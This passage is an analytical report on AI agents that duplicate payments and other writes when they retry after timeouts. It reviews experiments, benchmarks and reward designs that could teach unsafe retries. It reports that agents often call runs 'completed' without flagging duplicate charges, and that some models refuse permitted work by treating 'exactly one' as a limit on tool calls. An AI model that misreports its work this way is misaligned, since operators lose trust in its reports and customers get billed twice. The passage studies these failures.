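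Late commits fall in between. GPT-6 Astra's 25% is well below Claude Opus 5.5's 68%, although the small samples make the 95% intervals wide (13–42% and 51–82%). Two runs of the release announcement show how such a difference can arise. Opus posted to LinkedIn, got a timeout, checked the list of recent posts and posted again. The original appeared 90 seconds after Opus had sent it. Astra got the same timeout and also checked the list, but then asked the human operator instead of posting again, and only one announcement appeared on LinkedIn.

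Waiting longer before retrying did not prevent duplicates. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying created a duplicate, though nearly all of them had waited out a documented lag, measured from the error. Of the 297 that retried within a minute, 69% created a duplicate. The lower rate doesn't show that retrying quickly is safer, because this group probably includes many writes with keys, where there was no reason to wait. Of the 84 agents that never retried, about 99% achieved exactly one effect.

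Li also estimated how much of the explainable variation in duplicates came from the model and how much from the contract. Where a read-back could resolve the fault, the model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%. Where it couldn't, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. These shares depend on what Li compared. In the experiment with production harnesses, which used only strong models, the model's share for resolvable faults fell to 39%.

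The harness explained 3% of the variation in the first group and none in the second. With the usual contract, 26% of runs in the minimal harness had duplicates, compared with 27% to 30% in the other three. But Li had limited all four harnesses to Limbo's tools and given them the same opening instructions, which removed some of the ways harnesses normally differ.

### Offering a key on every write

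Li tested the effect of the contract by changing it while keeping the tasks, faults and models the same. Under the new contract, every non-idempotent write accepted an optional key, and each tool's description explained how the key worked. The four models were GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

Li also tested a protective layer called the guard. It attaches keys where the service accepts them, checks again after the documented lag, blocks repeat requests it can't verify, and reports unknown outcomes to the model. The table shows the share of runs with duplicates.

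| What happened | Usual contract | Usual contract, guard | Key on every write | Key on every write, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| HTTP 500 after the effect | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

With the usual contract, the guard eliminated duplicates from the first three faults but did not help with the last two. Adding keys without a guard cut late-commit duplicates from 61% to 9% and redelivery duplicates from 74% to 7%. The agents attached a key in 98% of runs with a fault, although nobody had told them to. These results are the study's strongest evidence for putting the protection at the endpoint, since a parameter and a sentence of documentation did more to prevent duplicates than any change to the model or harness.

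Nearly all of the remaining late-commit duplicates came from retries whose first attempt had carried no key. There were 56 of these retries, and 68% created a duplicate. Two other retries used an invented key. In the remaining 432 of 490 retries (88%), the agent reused its original key, and none created a duplicate. Limbo's handling of reused keys guaranteed that zero, so the informative finding is how often agents reused the key. Li suggests that a harness could deal with the other 58 retries by fixing one key for each intended action and replacing whatever key the model supplies.

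Other agents have been much less consistent about reusing keys. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a pilot with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that wrote blocks of Python containing several API calls and had to continue from the point of failure when a block failed partway. A wrapper returned the stored result if the model repeated a key, but the model gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote the code. The model took harmful actions in 6 of 17 cases without the wrapper and 5 of 17 with it. The paper also reports that Rubicon, another study of agents recovering from crashes, found new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

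The difference may come from how much the agent has to rewrite. In Limbo, the agent repeats a single timed-out call with the old key still visible, while in Trofimov and Novikov's pilot it rewrites a whole program. The pilot is very small and uses one weak model, but together with the Rubicon figure it suggests that Li's 88% is too optimistic for agents that write code or restart after a crash.

### How long an agent would have to wait

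If a service has a known limit on how long a request can remain in flight, waiting should work as well as a key. Li tested this with a layer that intercepts an identical repeat, waits until a set time after the original request (plus any documented lag), and checks again before it lets the repeat through. The original request always took effect after 90 seconds in one set of runs, and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in the other. The table gives exactly-once success under late commits and the average length of a run in simulated minutes.

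| Method | Fixed delay: success | Fixed delay: minutes | Variable delay: success | Variable delay: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes | not tested | not tested | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
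| Key on every write | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |
| Key on every write, guard | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |

With the fixed delay, waiting two minutes worked better than using keys, because some agents left the key off their first attempt. The wait added less than a minute to the average run. A company that knows its payment service drops every request after 90 seconds can reasonably wait instead of building key support.

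The variable delay is much harder. An hour's wait still left 16% of runs with duplicates, and the average run took 50 minutes. Keys did better in about one minute. Li also ran an ideal version that knew when each request would land and waited only as long as necessary. It reached 99% but took 19.5 minutes per run, still far longer than with a key.

How badly waiting does here depends on the delays that Li chose. They follow a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal weight to each doubling of the delay, so a request is as likely to take between one and two minutes as between one and two hours. The chance that a delay is no longer than Δ seconds is

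*P*(δ ≤ Δ) = ln(Δ/40) / ln(7200/40).

For one hour this comes to 87%, and the median delay is about nine minutes. In the cases Li drew, an hour covered 82% of delays, and the reported median was six minutes. Real queues may have far fewer hour-long delays, in which case a short wait would cover nearly all of them. The distribution ends at two hours, so waiting slightly longer than that would have prevented all of these duplicates, though few people would accept an agent that slow. Li's claim that no finite wait is enough applies only to delays without an upper limit.

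### How far software on the caller's side can go

Automatic retries in the client did more harm than any other measure Li tested. They cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because the client resent each lost charge within seconds, before the model saw an error and could check.

A developer could easily miss this, because automatic retries would look like an improvement on a dashboard that shows completion, speed and cost. Task success stayed at 100% for all four models, and the average run used 6.6 tool calls instead of 8.7, and about 30% fewer tokens.

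The guard raised exactly-once success from 59% to 76% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the weakest of the four models, but left Claude Opus 5.5 at 77%. It also made GPT-6 Sol escalate less often under late commits. The model instead checked and retried in 88% of these runs, up from 59%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. Li recommends that such a guard attach keys silently, or tell the model that the outcome is uncertain without saying that the guard will resolve it.

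To find the limit of what a better guard could achieve, Li built one that had access to the true state of the service, including requests in flight, which is impossible in practice. With the usual contract, this guard reached only 87% exactly-once success, and almost all of its 105 failures were redeliveries to endpoints without keys. The ordinary guard reached 99% when every write had a key.

### When having no list led to fewer duplicates

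In Limbo, the strongest models produced duplicates more often when they could check a list of recent actions, even an up-to-date one. Duplicates occurred in 13% of runs for writes that the agent couldn't look up, compared with 28% with an up-to-date list and 31% with a lagging one. These figures cover both late commits and the faults that a read-back can resolve. Agents without a list usually asked the operator, while those with one checked it, found nothing and sent the request again.

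Lag in the list also caused duplicates. When the acknowledgement was lost and the agent checked before resending, 13.4% of runs had duplicates if the list lagged, compared with 0.8% if it was current.

The low figure for writes without a list depends heavily on the operator. In Limbo, the operator answers after 15 simulated minutes and always knows what happened to any write that returned an error. Few businesses have someone who can look inside another company's payment service that quickly. The result also comes from a single endpoint, posting to X. It supports telling agents when to distrust a list, but it does not show that services should remove theirs.

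### What the words "exactly once" do

Each task asked for every action to happen exactly once, so Li reran part of the experiment on six models without that instruction. On faults that a read-back can resolve, duplicates rose from 12% to 22%. Most of that increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. Late-commit duplicates rose from 58% to 71%, and redelivery duplicates barely changed (74% to 75%). Real users rarely include such an instruction, so the rates without it probably better reflect ordinary use.

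The phrase could also make an agent too cautious. Retinraj gave GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna tasks that asked for "exactly one" invoice, ticket or charge, then told them that the outcome of the first attempt was uncertain. When that attempt had not taken effect, the models completed only 39 of 576 tasks. They completed all 576 after Retinraj added two sentences. The first explained that "exactly one" referred to the final effect, not the number of attempts, and the second said when to check and retry. In a separate test with only the first sentence added, the models completed 276 of 288 tasks.

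The models had apparently read "exactly one" as a limit on tool calls. This didn't happen in Limbo, where agents completed 99% of tasks when the request had never executed. Small differences in the task or its wording may explain the gap. A developer who adds the phrase to a prompt should test it both with requests that arrived and with requests that never did.

### Reports that leave out the duplicate

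Each Limbo run ends with a report in which the agent gives the task's status and lists any operations whose outcome it is unsure of. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs, and in 80% it did so without listing anything as uncertain, so someone reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

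Going by the rates in Li's paper, roughly 85% of the duplicates came from late commits and redeliveries, so the problem isn't mainly dishonesty. After a redelivery, the agent has received a normal confirmation, so "completed" is an honest report of what it knows. But with a late commit, the agent has seen a timeout and resent the request, so it could at least have mentioned the risk of a duplicate. Li doesn't give separate figures for the two.

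Trofimov and Novikov report that Rubicon found the same pattern in 30 live runs, where agents reported completion without mentioning repeated effects. They say Rubicon also showed that the scoring program of τ²-bench, a successor to the shop benchmark τ-bench, accepts a refund that the agent issued twice. A company that judges its agents by their own reports, or by whether the task ended in the right state, could therefore miss most duplicates.

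### From simulated faults to real ones

The two propositions carry over to production best because they don't depend on Limbo's services or on any model. If an endpoint accepts no key, gives no limit on delays and can't report pending requests, checking can't guarantee exactly one charge. An engineer can find out whether an endpoint meets these conditions by reading its documentation or asking the company that runs it.

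The percentages carry over less well. Li put a fault into almost every run, so "56%" means 56% of runs with a late commit, and nobody has published how often late commits happen to agents in production. Late commits could matter even if they were uncommon. If the duplicate rate is 0.5% after a lost acknowledgement and 56% after a late commit, late commits would cause half of the duplicates when only about one in 110 of the timed-out writes that took effect were late. If one in 20 were late, they would cause about 85%. These calculations assume that the strongest models behave as they did in Limbo and that the endpoints are similar.

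Several of the most useful results are also exploratory. Li registered six hypotheses before the main experiment. Three held up, including the predictions that writes with a lagging or missing read-back would have more duplicates and that agents would often fail to report them. One was inconclusive, and one failed because the guard didn't bring duplicates down to 2% in every harness. The last held only in part, since the contract mattered more than the model in the pooled data but the harness didn't have the predicted effect. Li later added the split between faults that a read-back can resolve and those it can't, as well as the tests of keys on every write, waiting, and removing the "exactly once" sentence. The effects of keys are so large that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but Li had already seen the main results when choosing what to test next.

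Limbo is a preprint by one researcher, Li, who reached all nine models through one gateway with its default settings. Liu and colleagues, Retinraj, and Trofimov and Novikov have since discussed it, but none reran it, and Li had promised to release the code and data only on publication. UndoBench, by Sah and colleagues, comes closest to independent support. It found that keys helped only at endpoints that recognised them, and in five workflows whose endpoints did not, all 400 trials produced duplicates. Its main study covered only lost acknowledgements, so it confirms that the endpoint's contract matters but not Li's figures for late commits or redelivery.

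Trofimov and Novikov's main study is closer to ordinary use in one respect, because nobody injected the faults. They examined recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, in which an agent's own code had crashed after completing some of its writes. They estimate that 24.6% of the recoveries did harm that lasted to the end of the run (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries in their sample repeated an earlier effect. Many of these duplicates were the kind that checking can prevent, because no reply had gone missing and the agent could have looked up what the crashed code had already done. The remaining third deleted users' data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. An idempotency key does not prevent a wrong order that the agent places only once.

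## Whether practice environments teach agents to retry unsafely

In Limbo, GPT-4.1 usually created a duplicate when a lookup could have prevented it, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Both faced the same failures, so the difference comes from the models, and probably in part from how OpenAI trained them.

Agents may learn to retry unsafely from simulated APIs. Developers who train an agent to make payments normally use a mock endpoint instead of real cards. If failed calls to the mock never take effect, the agent can always repeat them without charging twice. After thousands of these failures, it could learn to retry whenever a call times out, and then do the same with a real payment service. This would happen only if training environments simulate failures this way and agents carry the habit over to real services.

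### When a check is worth its cost

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training makes the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the program gives a reward of 1 if the customer ends up with exactly one 40-dollar charge, and 0 otherwise. The agent posts the charge and gets a timeout. Let *p* be the chance that the charge took effect anyway, and *v* the reward the agent loses by making one extra read.

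A blind retry bills the customer twice whenever the original request took effect, so its average reward is 1 − *p*. Checking a reliable list of charges first always results in one charge, so its average reward is 1 − *v*. Checking earns a higher average reward than a blind retry only when *p* is greater than *v*. An agent that stops without checking is right only if the original request took effect, so its average reward is *p*. The table shows the average rewards when *v* is 0.02.

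| Chance that the timed-out charge took effect (*p*) | Blind retry | Check first | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In a mock where failed calls never take effect, *p* is 0, so blind retry is the best policy if a lookup carries any penalty. The bottom row shows the opposite defect. If every timed-out write in the mock took effect, the model would learn to stop without checking and would leave real customers unbilled when a charge fails.

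Few scoring programs deduct points for a lookup directly. A lookup usually lowers the score through a step limit or a bonus for short answers, and the reduction may be zero. If *p* and *v* are both zero, blind retry and checking earn the same reward, so the reward provides no incentive to change the model's existing habit.

A very small cost can still matter because of how the training algorithm works. The reinforcement learning studies discussed below use GRPO or a variant of it, which compares a group of attempts at the same task. It converts each reward *R* into an advantage,

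*Â* = (*R* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *ε*),

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and *ε* is a tiny constant. Take eight attempts at the charge in a mock with *p* = 0, and let four of them retry blindly and four check first. The rewards are 1 and 0.98, and the advantages come to about +1 and −1. That is the same push as if the four checking attempts had failed outright.

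If one of the checking attempts fails for an unrelated reason and earns 0, the blind retries get an advantage of about 0.40 and the other checking attempts about 0.34, so the difference nearly disappears. A harmless mock would therefore teach blind retries mainly on tasks that the model already completes almost every time.

The scoring program also has to detect duplicates. If it detects a fraction *c* of them, blind retry scores 1 − *cp*, and checking scores higher only when *cp* is greater than *v*. If the program never counts extra charges, a blind retry after an ambiguous timeout scores the same as one after a request that had no effect.

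If training never includes stale reads, so that the list of charges is always current, the model can learn to check the list before retrying but treat an empty list as proof that the charge failed. It would then create a duplicate when the original charge commits after the check.

### Environments where a repeated call changes nothing

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (March 2026), Wu, Sun and colleagues tested how tool errors during training affect an agent. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency, and made each tool call fail with a fixed probability between 0% and 10%. Failed calls returned a message that the tool was unavailable. They then tested the trained models with no simulated tool failures.

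Failure rates of up to 5% made little difference. At 10%, training was slower and less stable, and the resulting model planned clearly worse trips. Wu and colleagues think the errors kept the agent from finishing trips, so it rarely earned the rewards it needed to learn from. The example trips from an earlier stage of training averaged 9.2 tool calls. If calls fail independently, about 62% of trips that long would contain at least one failure at a 10% rate, and 38% at a 5% rate.

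The experiment provides no evidence about duplicates, because TravelPlanner's six tools only look up information such as flights. Repeating a search after an error is correct, and the score depends on the final itinerary. A model might apply the same habit to payments, or it might distinguish reads from writes, but the experiment didn't test this.

Wu and colleagues conclude that "environmental stability is critical to prevent policy degradation". This is sensible advice for search tools, but a developer who follows it with payment tools would remove the failures from which a model could learn to check whether a request went through before retrying it.

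Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, trained small models to recover from errors, and the training didn't run any API. The model writes a tool call, and a program compares it with a reference call. If the call is malformed or doesn't fully match, the program adds an error message to the conversation, and the model makes several new attempts from there. Malformed calls get a standard parser message. For other mistakes, a second language model is given both calls and writes a realistic error message, for instance that a field requires a different value.

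In this setup, a correct call never produces an error, so training never includes a timeout on a request that worked. Repeating a failed call unchanged doesn't help, because the call itself was wrong. This training therefore discourages blind retries, contrary to the suspicion about mocks. Zhang and colleagues intended this, since they had seen small models repeat an invalid call until the conversation collapsed.

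The model may also learn to respond to any error by editing the call and sending it again, because in its training an error always means that the call was wrong and changed nothing. This habit is risky at a payment service. If the service charges the card and then returns HTTP 500, the agent might reword the description and resend the charge. The edit would also change any idempotency key computed from the request body.

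Checking first also lowers the reward in this environment. Each training example is a single decision with one reference call, so a model that responds to an error with a lookup loses points unless the reference is that lookup. Choosing the wrong function loses at least half of the correctness score. With the weights Zhang and colleagues used, this is between a sixth and a half of the maximum reward, far more than the 0.02 in the example above.

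On a test of multi-step tasks, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 42.75% to 46.75% and its recovery rate after errors by 5.7 percentage points. These figures count tasks that eventually succeeded, so they don't show how often a write happened twice.

### Environments with real writes

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, came closer to the conditions of a real service. They had AI agents build 557 simulated services, each with a database and working tools, modelled on popular MCP servers. Some of these tools book hotels or update records, so a repeated call can do damage.

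Dong and colleagues ran agents on nine public benchmarks to decide which errors to simulate. They collected 177,700 tool responses, of which 24,510 (14%) were errors, and sorted the errors into eight families. Server errors such as HTTP 500 made up 34% of the errors, timeouts 15% and broken connections 0.3%. These three types, which together made up almost half of the errors, can occur after a write has succeeded.

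While building the training data, they replaced each tool response with an error with probability 0.2:

*o*(train) = *J*(*o*) with probability 0.2, and *o* otherwise.

Here *o* is the true response, and *J* replaces it with an error appropriate to the tool. If the tool has already run by then, the hotel is booked and the agent just hasn't received the acknowledgement. The formula suggests that the tool runs first, but the software could also skip the call or undo its effect before returning the error.

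If the effects do stand, *p* is 1 for every valid write whose response *J* replaces. A blind retry would book a second room, but an agent that assumed every apparently failed booking had worked would be right each time. Some errors would also mislead in a way that real ones rarely do. For example, *J* could return "permission denied" for a booking that had gone through, because it draws evenly from all the error families that suit a tool.

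The model can learn to avoid making a second booking only if the verifier, the program that checks the outcome, rejects outcomes with two bookings. A verifier that checks for at least one booking would accept them.

The written advice in *Agent-Reflex* is clearer than its error injection. For timeouts, it recommends checking whether anything changed before retrying (verify-then-retry). For server errors, it recommends retrying with limited pauses and then switching to another endpoint. It doesn't mention a check there, although a server error can leave it just as unclear whether the request took effect.

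Dong and colleagues also built advice about each service into the training. The model first attempts a task without the advice, then scores its own actions again with the advice in its context. Training favours the actions that the advice makes more likely. A developer could use this method to teach agents to check before retrying, even where the reward doesn't count duplicates.

During reinforcement learning, two of every eight attempts included simulated errors. The finished model scored 29.1 on a benchmark of noisy tools and users, compared with 12.3 for the model it started from. Without the rescoring step, its score on one part of the benchmark fell from 45.9 to 43.7. The training evidently helped with unreliable tools in general, but these scores don't count repeated writes separately.

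Some of the exercises also give no practice in repairing a duplicate. When an attempt went wrong, Dong and colleagues restored the environment to its state before the mistaken turn and had the model continue from there. If the mistake was a second booking, the reset removed that booking, so the model did not have to cancel it.

### Practice without timeouts

A model may also get no practice with timeouts. In October 2026, Szot, Abnar and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, a training study based on 64 simulated apps with 10,472 functions, 6,266 of which write data. They generated 458,752 tasks and trained 849 models to find out which mix of apps, tasks and data works best.

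Their environments are deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point always produce the same result. The tools run code directly on a database, with no simulated network that could lose a reply. A model trained only in these environments never encounters a timeout, so it doesn't learn that blind retries work after one.

The agent may still meet a related problem. It writes blocks of Python that can call several functions, and if a block crashes, it sees the error and continues. Suppose a block orders a mug and then crashes while reading the order number. The order presumably stands, so rerunning the whole block buys a second mug. Trofimov and Novikov found mistakes like this in AppWorld, which Szot and colleagues used as one of their tests.

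If an agent told to order a red mug orders two, the verifier that scores the task could catch the duplicate. Each environment logs changes to its database, and the verifier can use information about past changes. But a language model wrote a separate verifier for each task, and the model was prompted only to write a check that the task was complete. It could easily have written one that passes with two orders.

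The calculation with *p* and *v* doesn't apply directly here, because the smaller models learned by imitating a larger one, GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 attempted each task up to four times, and the smaller models copied its first successful attempt. They would copy a double order only if GLM-5.2 made one and the verifier missed it. GLM-5.2 was also instructed to make sure that everything was working before any irreversible change.

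The results are somewhat encouraging. After practice in a deterministic environment, a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate on the harder part of AppWorld rose from 26% to 77%. A run counts as a success only if the agent reaches the goal without unintended changes, so a lasting duplicate should normally count as a failure. Such practice evidently doesn't prevent a model from completing tasks cleanly in another environment where no replies go missing.

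### A benchmark that gives no credit for checking

Benchmarks can shape training too, because developers often train for what a benchmark measures. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 short tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance. For six kinds of disturbance, the harness intercepts the agent's first tool call, returns an error such as a timeout, rate limit or HTTP 5xx, and scores the agent's next turn. The agent gets full credit for retrying with the correct call and zero for giving up or making a wrong call.

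An agent that used that turn to check whether the first call had worked would apparently also score zero, since the lookup isn't the expected call. In the terms used above, *v* is 1, so no value of *p* could make checking worthwhile. A duplicate doesn't lower the score, because the score depends only on the call the agent writes.

Giving full credit for a retry makes little sense after some of these errors, such as HTTP 401 and 403, which mean that the caller lacks permission. Dong and colleagues advise agents to get new credentials or ask for authorisation, because sending the same request again isn't enough.

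The scoring is reasonable for a weather request, where an agent that stops after one temporary error has failed. For a charge at an endpoint without keys or a lookup, stopping and reporting that the outcome is uncertain may be the best choice, but it would also score zero. Zhou and colleagues used these errors only for testing, though they suggest training with error responses and a reward that takes retries into account as a next step. If a developer copied the benchmark's scoring for that training, the result would closely resemble the harmful mock in the original claim.

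The table compares the five setups.

| Setup | What happens to a call that gets an error | Do the tools write? | Can a lookup be out of date? | Does the score count extra effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Nothing changes, because calls only read | No | No simulated delay | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | The call was wrong and never runs | Calls are never run | No lookup to run | No |
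| Dong and colleagues | Its effect may stand | Yes | Not among the eight error families | Depends on the verifier |
| Szot and colleagues | Earlier calls in a crashed block probably stand | Yes | No | Depends on the verifier |
| Zhou and colleagues (testing only) | The harness intercepts the call | The score ignores effects | No credit for a lookup | No |

None of these environments clearly has all the features suspected of teaching unsafe retries: tools that write data, failed calls that never take effect, and a reward for repeating the call. But these are research projects, and AI companies rarely publish how their own training environments handle a timeout.

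### Training that made a model more persistent

The best evidence that training can change how readily a model retries comes from a second experiment by Zhou and colleagues. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and an existing training method called ToolRL. They trained one version on clean examples and another on examples with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions. Neither version's training included timeouts or any other runtime errors.

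The researchers then tested both versions on the six kinds of runtime error, with 1,194 test cases each. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Training examples | Correct retry | Gave up | Wrong call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 386 (32%) | 380 (32%) | 428 (36%) |
| Disturbed | 492 (41%) | about 240 (20%) | about 462 (39%) |

The model trained on disturbed examples gave up much less often. Zhou and colleagues call this "a more persistent retry policy" and note that it appeared even though training included no runtime errors. A model can therefore become more likely to retry even if it was never trained on harmless timeouts, which weakens the case for blaming mock failures in particular.

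The wrong calls made by the model trained on clean examples were typically to the same tool with a slightly changed argument. When a call makes a real charge, this kind of retry is the hardest for software to recognise as a duplicate.

Training without failures seems to have made models less likely to retry. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct retried correctly in about 37% of cases before ToolRL and 32% after. The other two models that Zhou and colleagues tested before and after ToolRL also got slightly worse. A version trained to imitate examples without failures retried correctly in only about 2% of cases. If such training made models retry recklessly, these rates should have risen.

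The models are small, and the comparison between clean and disturbed examples uses only one model trained on each. The benchmark also doesn't distinguish requests that make a charge from requests that run a search. The experiment shows that persistence can change as a side effect of other training, but it doesn't show that persistence leads to duplicate effects.

### An experiment that could settle the question

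None of these five studies trains one model on harmless failures and another on ambiguous ones and then counts duplicates. The experiment would not be hard to design. It needs one starting model, an environment with tools that write, and three versions of the training:

- no timeouts
- harmless timeouts, where the harness returns the error without running the write
- ambiguous timeouts, with the same wording and frequency, where half of the writes run before the error

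The scoring program would require exactly one effect in all three. The researchers would then test the trained models and the starting model on services none of them had seen. As in Sun's study, each timeout would occur once after the write had taken effect and once when it had not, and an effect ledger would count duplicate and missing actions.

If practice on mocks teaches unsafe retries, the model trained on harmless timeouts should duplicate more writes than both the starting model and the model trained without timeouts. Comparing it only with the model trained on ambiguous timeouts would not be enough, because that model could make fewer duplicates if ambiguous practice helps, even if harmless practice does no damage.

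A fourth version of the environment could combine ambiguous timeouts with a grading program that ignores duplicate effects. If a model trained in it also retried without checking whether the first request had worked, realistic failures would not be enough to teach safe retries unless the score also counted effects.

The researchers would need about 290 test runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between duplicate rates of 20% and 30%. They would also need to train several copies of each version, because two models trained the same way can behave differently by chance. Wu and colleagues report 176 GPU-hours for a comparable training run with a 3-billion-parameter model. At that rate, training three copies of each of the first three versions would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, which many university groups could manage. The result might not apply to frontier models, which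 have far more varied training.

### Other places the habit could come from

Li found in Limbo that frontier models already check in most cases where they can, so practice has not given them a general habit of blind retries. Their developers may use ambiguous failures in training, or other training may outweigh the effect of harmless failures. GPT-4.1, the oldest model in Limbo, did worst, which also counts somewhat against the suspicion that mocks teach unsafe retries. Training with simulated tools has probably grown since OpenAI built GPT-4.1, so if mocks were the main cause, newer models should do worse.

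A model that retries blindly may have learned to do so from code written by people. If it has read many retry loops like those in client libraries, it could imitate them without ever training on a mock endpoint. None of the five studies measures this, but it seems at least as plausible as the explanation based on mocks.

Instructions can produce the same behaviour without a change in training, as they did for Mansoor and colleagues' retry-only agent. Duplicates in Limbo also became more common when Li left out the instruction to perform each action exactly once.

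Automatic retries in the client or harness can also create duplicate requests that look like the model's decisions. A developer can rule this out by comparing the tool calls the model wrote with the requests the client sent.

Separating the influence of code from that of mock endpoints is harder. A developer would have to test the model on the same ambiguous timeouts before and after it practiced with tools. If the model already retried blindly before practicing, the mocks did not create the habit, though they may have strengthened it.

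Anyone with access to a training environment can at least measure *p* by counting the writes that returned a timeout and how many of those changed the database. If none did, the reward gave the model no reason to check before retrying.

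## How a training reward could penalise unsafe retries

A training environment can include requests that time out after the charge has gone through and still teach agents to retry blindly, if its scoring program doesn't check for duplicate charges. The program can deduct points for duplicates, but an agent can also avoid that penalty by never retrying, which leaves some customers unbilled. The reward therefore also has to discourage agents from abandoning charges that haven't gone through.

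Most ideas for a reward that penalises unsafe retries are still proposals. Researchers have trained agents with rewards that penalise repeated calls, but apparently more to stop the agents from getting stuck in loops than to prevent double charges.

### One timeout in three worlds

Suppose an agent posts the 40-dollar charge to an endpoint without idempotency keys and gets a timeout. The charge may never have executed, may have executed but the reply was lost, or may still be in flight and commit later. Assume these three cases are equally likely, and that the service has an up-to-date list of charges that doesn't show requests in flight. The table gives the final number of charges.

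| What the agent does | Not executed | Executed | Late commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Verify-then-retry | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stop and report uncertainty | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest scoring program gives 1 point if a charge exists. A stricter one gives the point only for exactly one charge. It can also subtract 1 for each duplicate, and 1 for a missing charge. These are the average rewards:

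| What the agent does | A charge exists | Exactly one charge | Exactly one, minus 1 per duplicate | Exactly one, minus 1 per duplicate or omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Verify-then-retry | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Stop and report uncertainty | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If the scoring program only looks for a charge, retrying blindly scores as well as checking first, and scores better if the reward deducts anything for the lookup. Such a program could miss many duplicates. When Sah and colleagues had two stronger models resend without checking after an ambiguous failure, Gemini 3.8 Flash duplicated an effect in 66% of trials and GLM-5.2 in 51%. UndoBench doesn't count these trials as recoveries, but a program that only checked that the record existed could have passed them.

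A reward based on the exact number of charges ranks blind retry last but ties checking with stopping. Both are right when the charge executed. In the other two cases the list of charges is empty, so the agent that checks will retry and the agent that stops will not, and each is right in one of those cases.

The extra penalty for duplicates breaks this tie in favour of stopping. An agent trained with it would learn to leave one customer in three unbilled. An equal penalty for omissions only restores the tie. To make checking score higher than stopping, the developer has to decide that a missing charge is worse than a double one and penalise it more.

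Deducting points only for duplicates would be even worse, because it would rate a runtime that never recovers the same as one that always does. In Xu's crash experiment, neither the full runtime nor the version that didn't check what had happened repeated any effects in 100 trials, but the full version recovered in all 100 and the other in none.

### When a penalty leads to stopping

The tie depends on the assumption that the three worlds are equally likely. Let *q*₀, *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities that the charge never executed, executed, or commits late. Let *D* be the penalty for a duplicate and *M* the penalty for an omission. The average rewards are

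checking: *q*₀ + *q*₁ − *Dq*₂

stopping: *q*₁ + *q*₂ − *Mq*₀

so checking earns more when *q*₀(1 + *M*) > *q*₂(1 + *D*). Checking also beats blind retry by *q*₁(1 + *D*), less the cost of the lookup.

Suppose that 60% of timed-out charges never executed, 35% executed and 5% commit late. With a penalty of 1 for duplicates and none for omissions, checking earns 0.90, stopping 0.40 and blind retry 0.20. Stopping becomes the best policy only if the duplicate penalty exceeds 11. So a penalty for duplicates doesn't necessarily make an agent too cautious, but it does when late commits make up a large share of the timeouts in training. That could easily happen if a developer adds many late commits because they are the hardest case.

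Suppose the agent can ask a human operator who always settles the charge correctly, and each request lowers the reward by *h*. An agent that checks first and asks only when the list is empty then averages a reward of 1 − 2*h*/3 across the three equally likely worlds. This beats verify-then-retry under the exact count when *h* is below 1/2. If *h* is zero, the agent gains nothing by checking first and may send every timeout to the operator.

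The training algorithm can also cancel the penalty, because GRPO normalises rewards by their mean and spread within a group of attempts. Suppose eight attempts all face a late commit, and four check and retry while four stop. Under the exact count, those that retry get 0 and those that stop get 1. The duplicate penalty lowers the 0 to −1, but the normalised advantages are about −1 and +1 either way, so the penalty has no effect.

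A training environment built like Limbo would have this problem, because Li fixes the hidden world for each task. Training with GRPO would work better if the world varied between attempts at the same task. Limbo returns the same error, byte for byte, whatever happened at the service. This would be worth keeping, because otherwise the agent could learn to recognise the world from the wording of the error.

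### What changes when the service accepts keys

If the first request carried an idempotency key and the service handles keys properly, retrying with the same key produces one charge in all three worlds. Retrying then earns an average of 1 under all four scoring methods, while stopping still earns 2/3, or 1/3 with the omission penalty. The agent can finish the work without risking a duplicate, and even the plain exact count rewards it for retrying.

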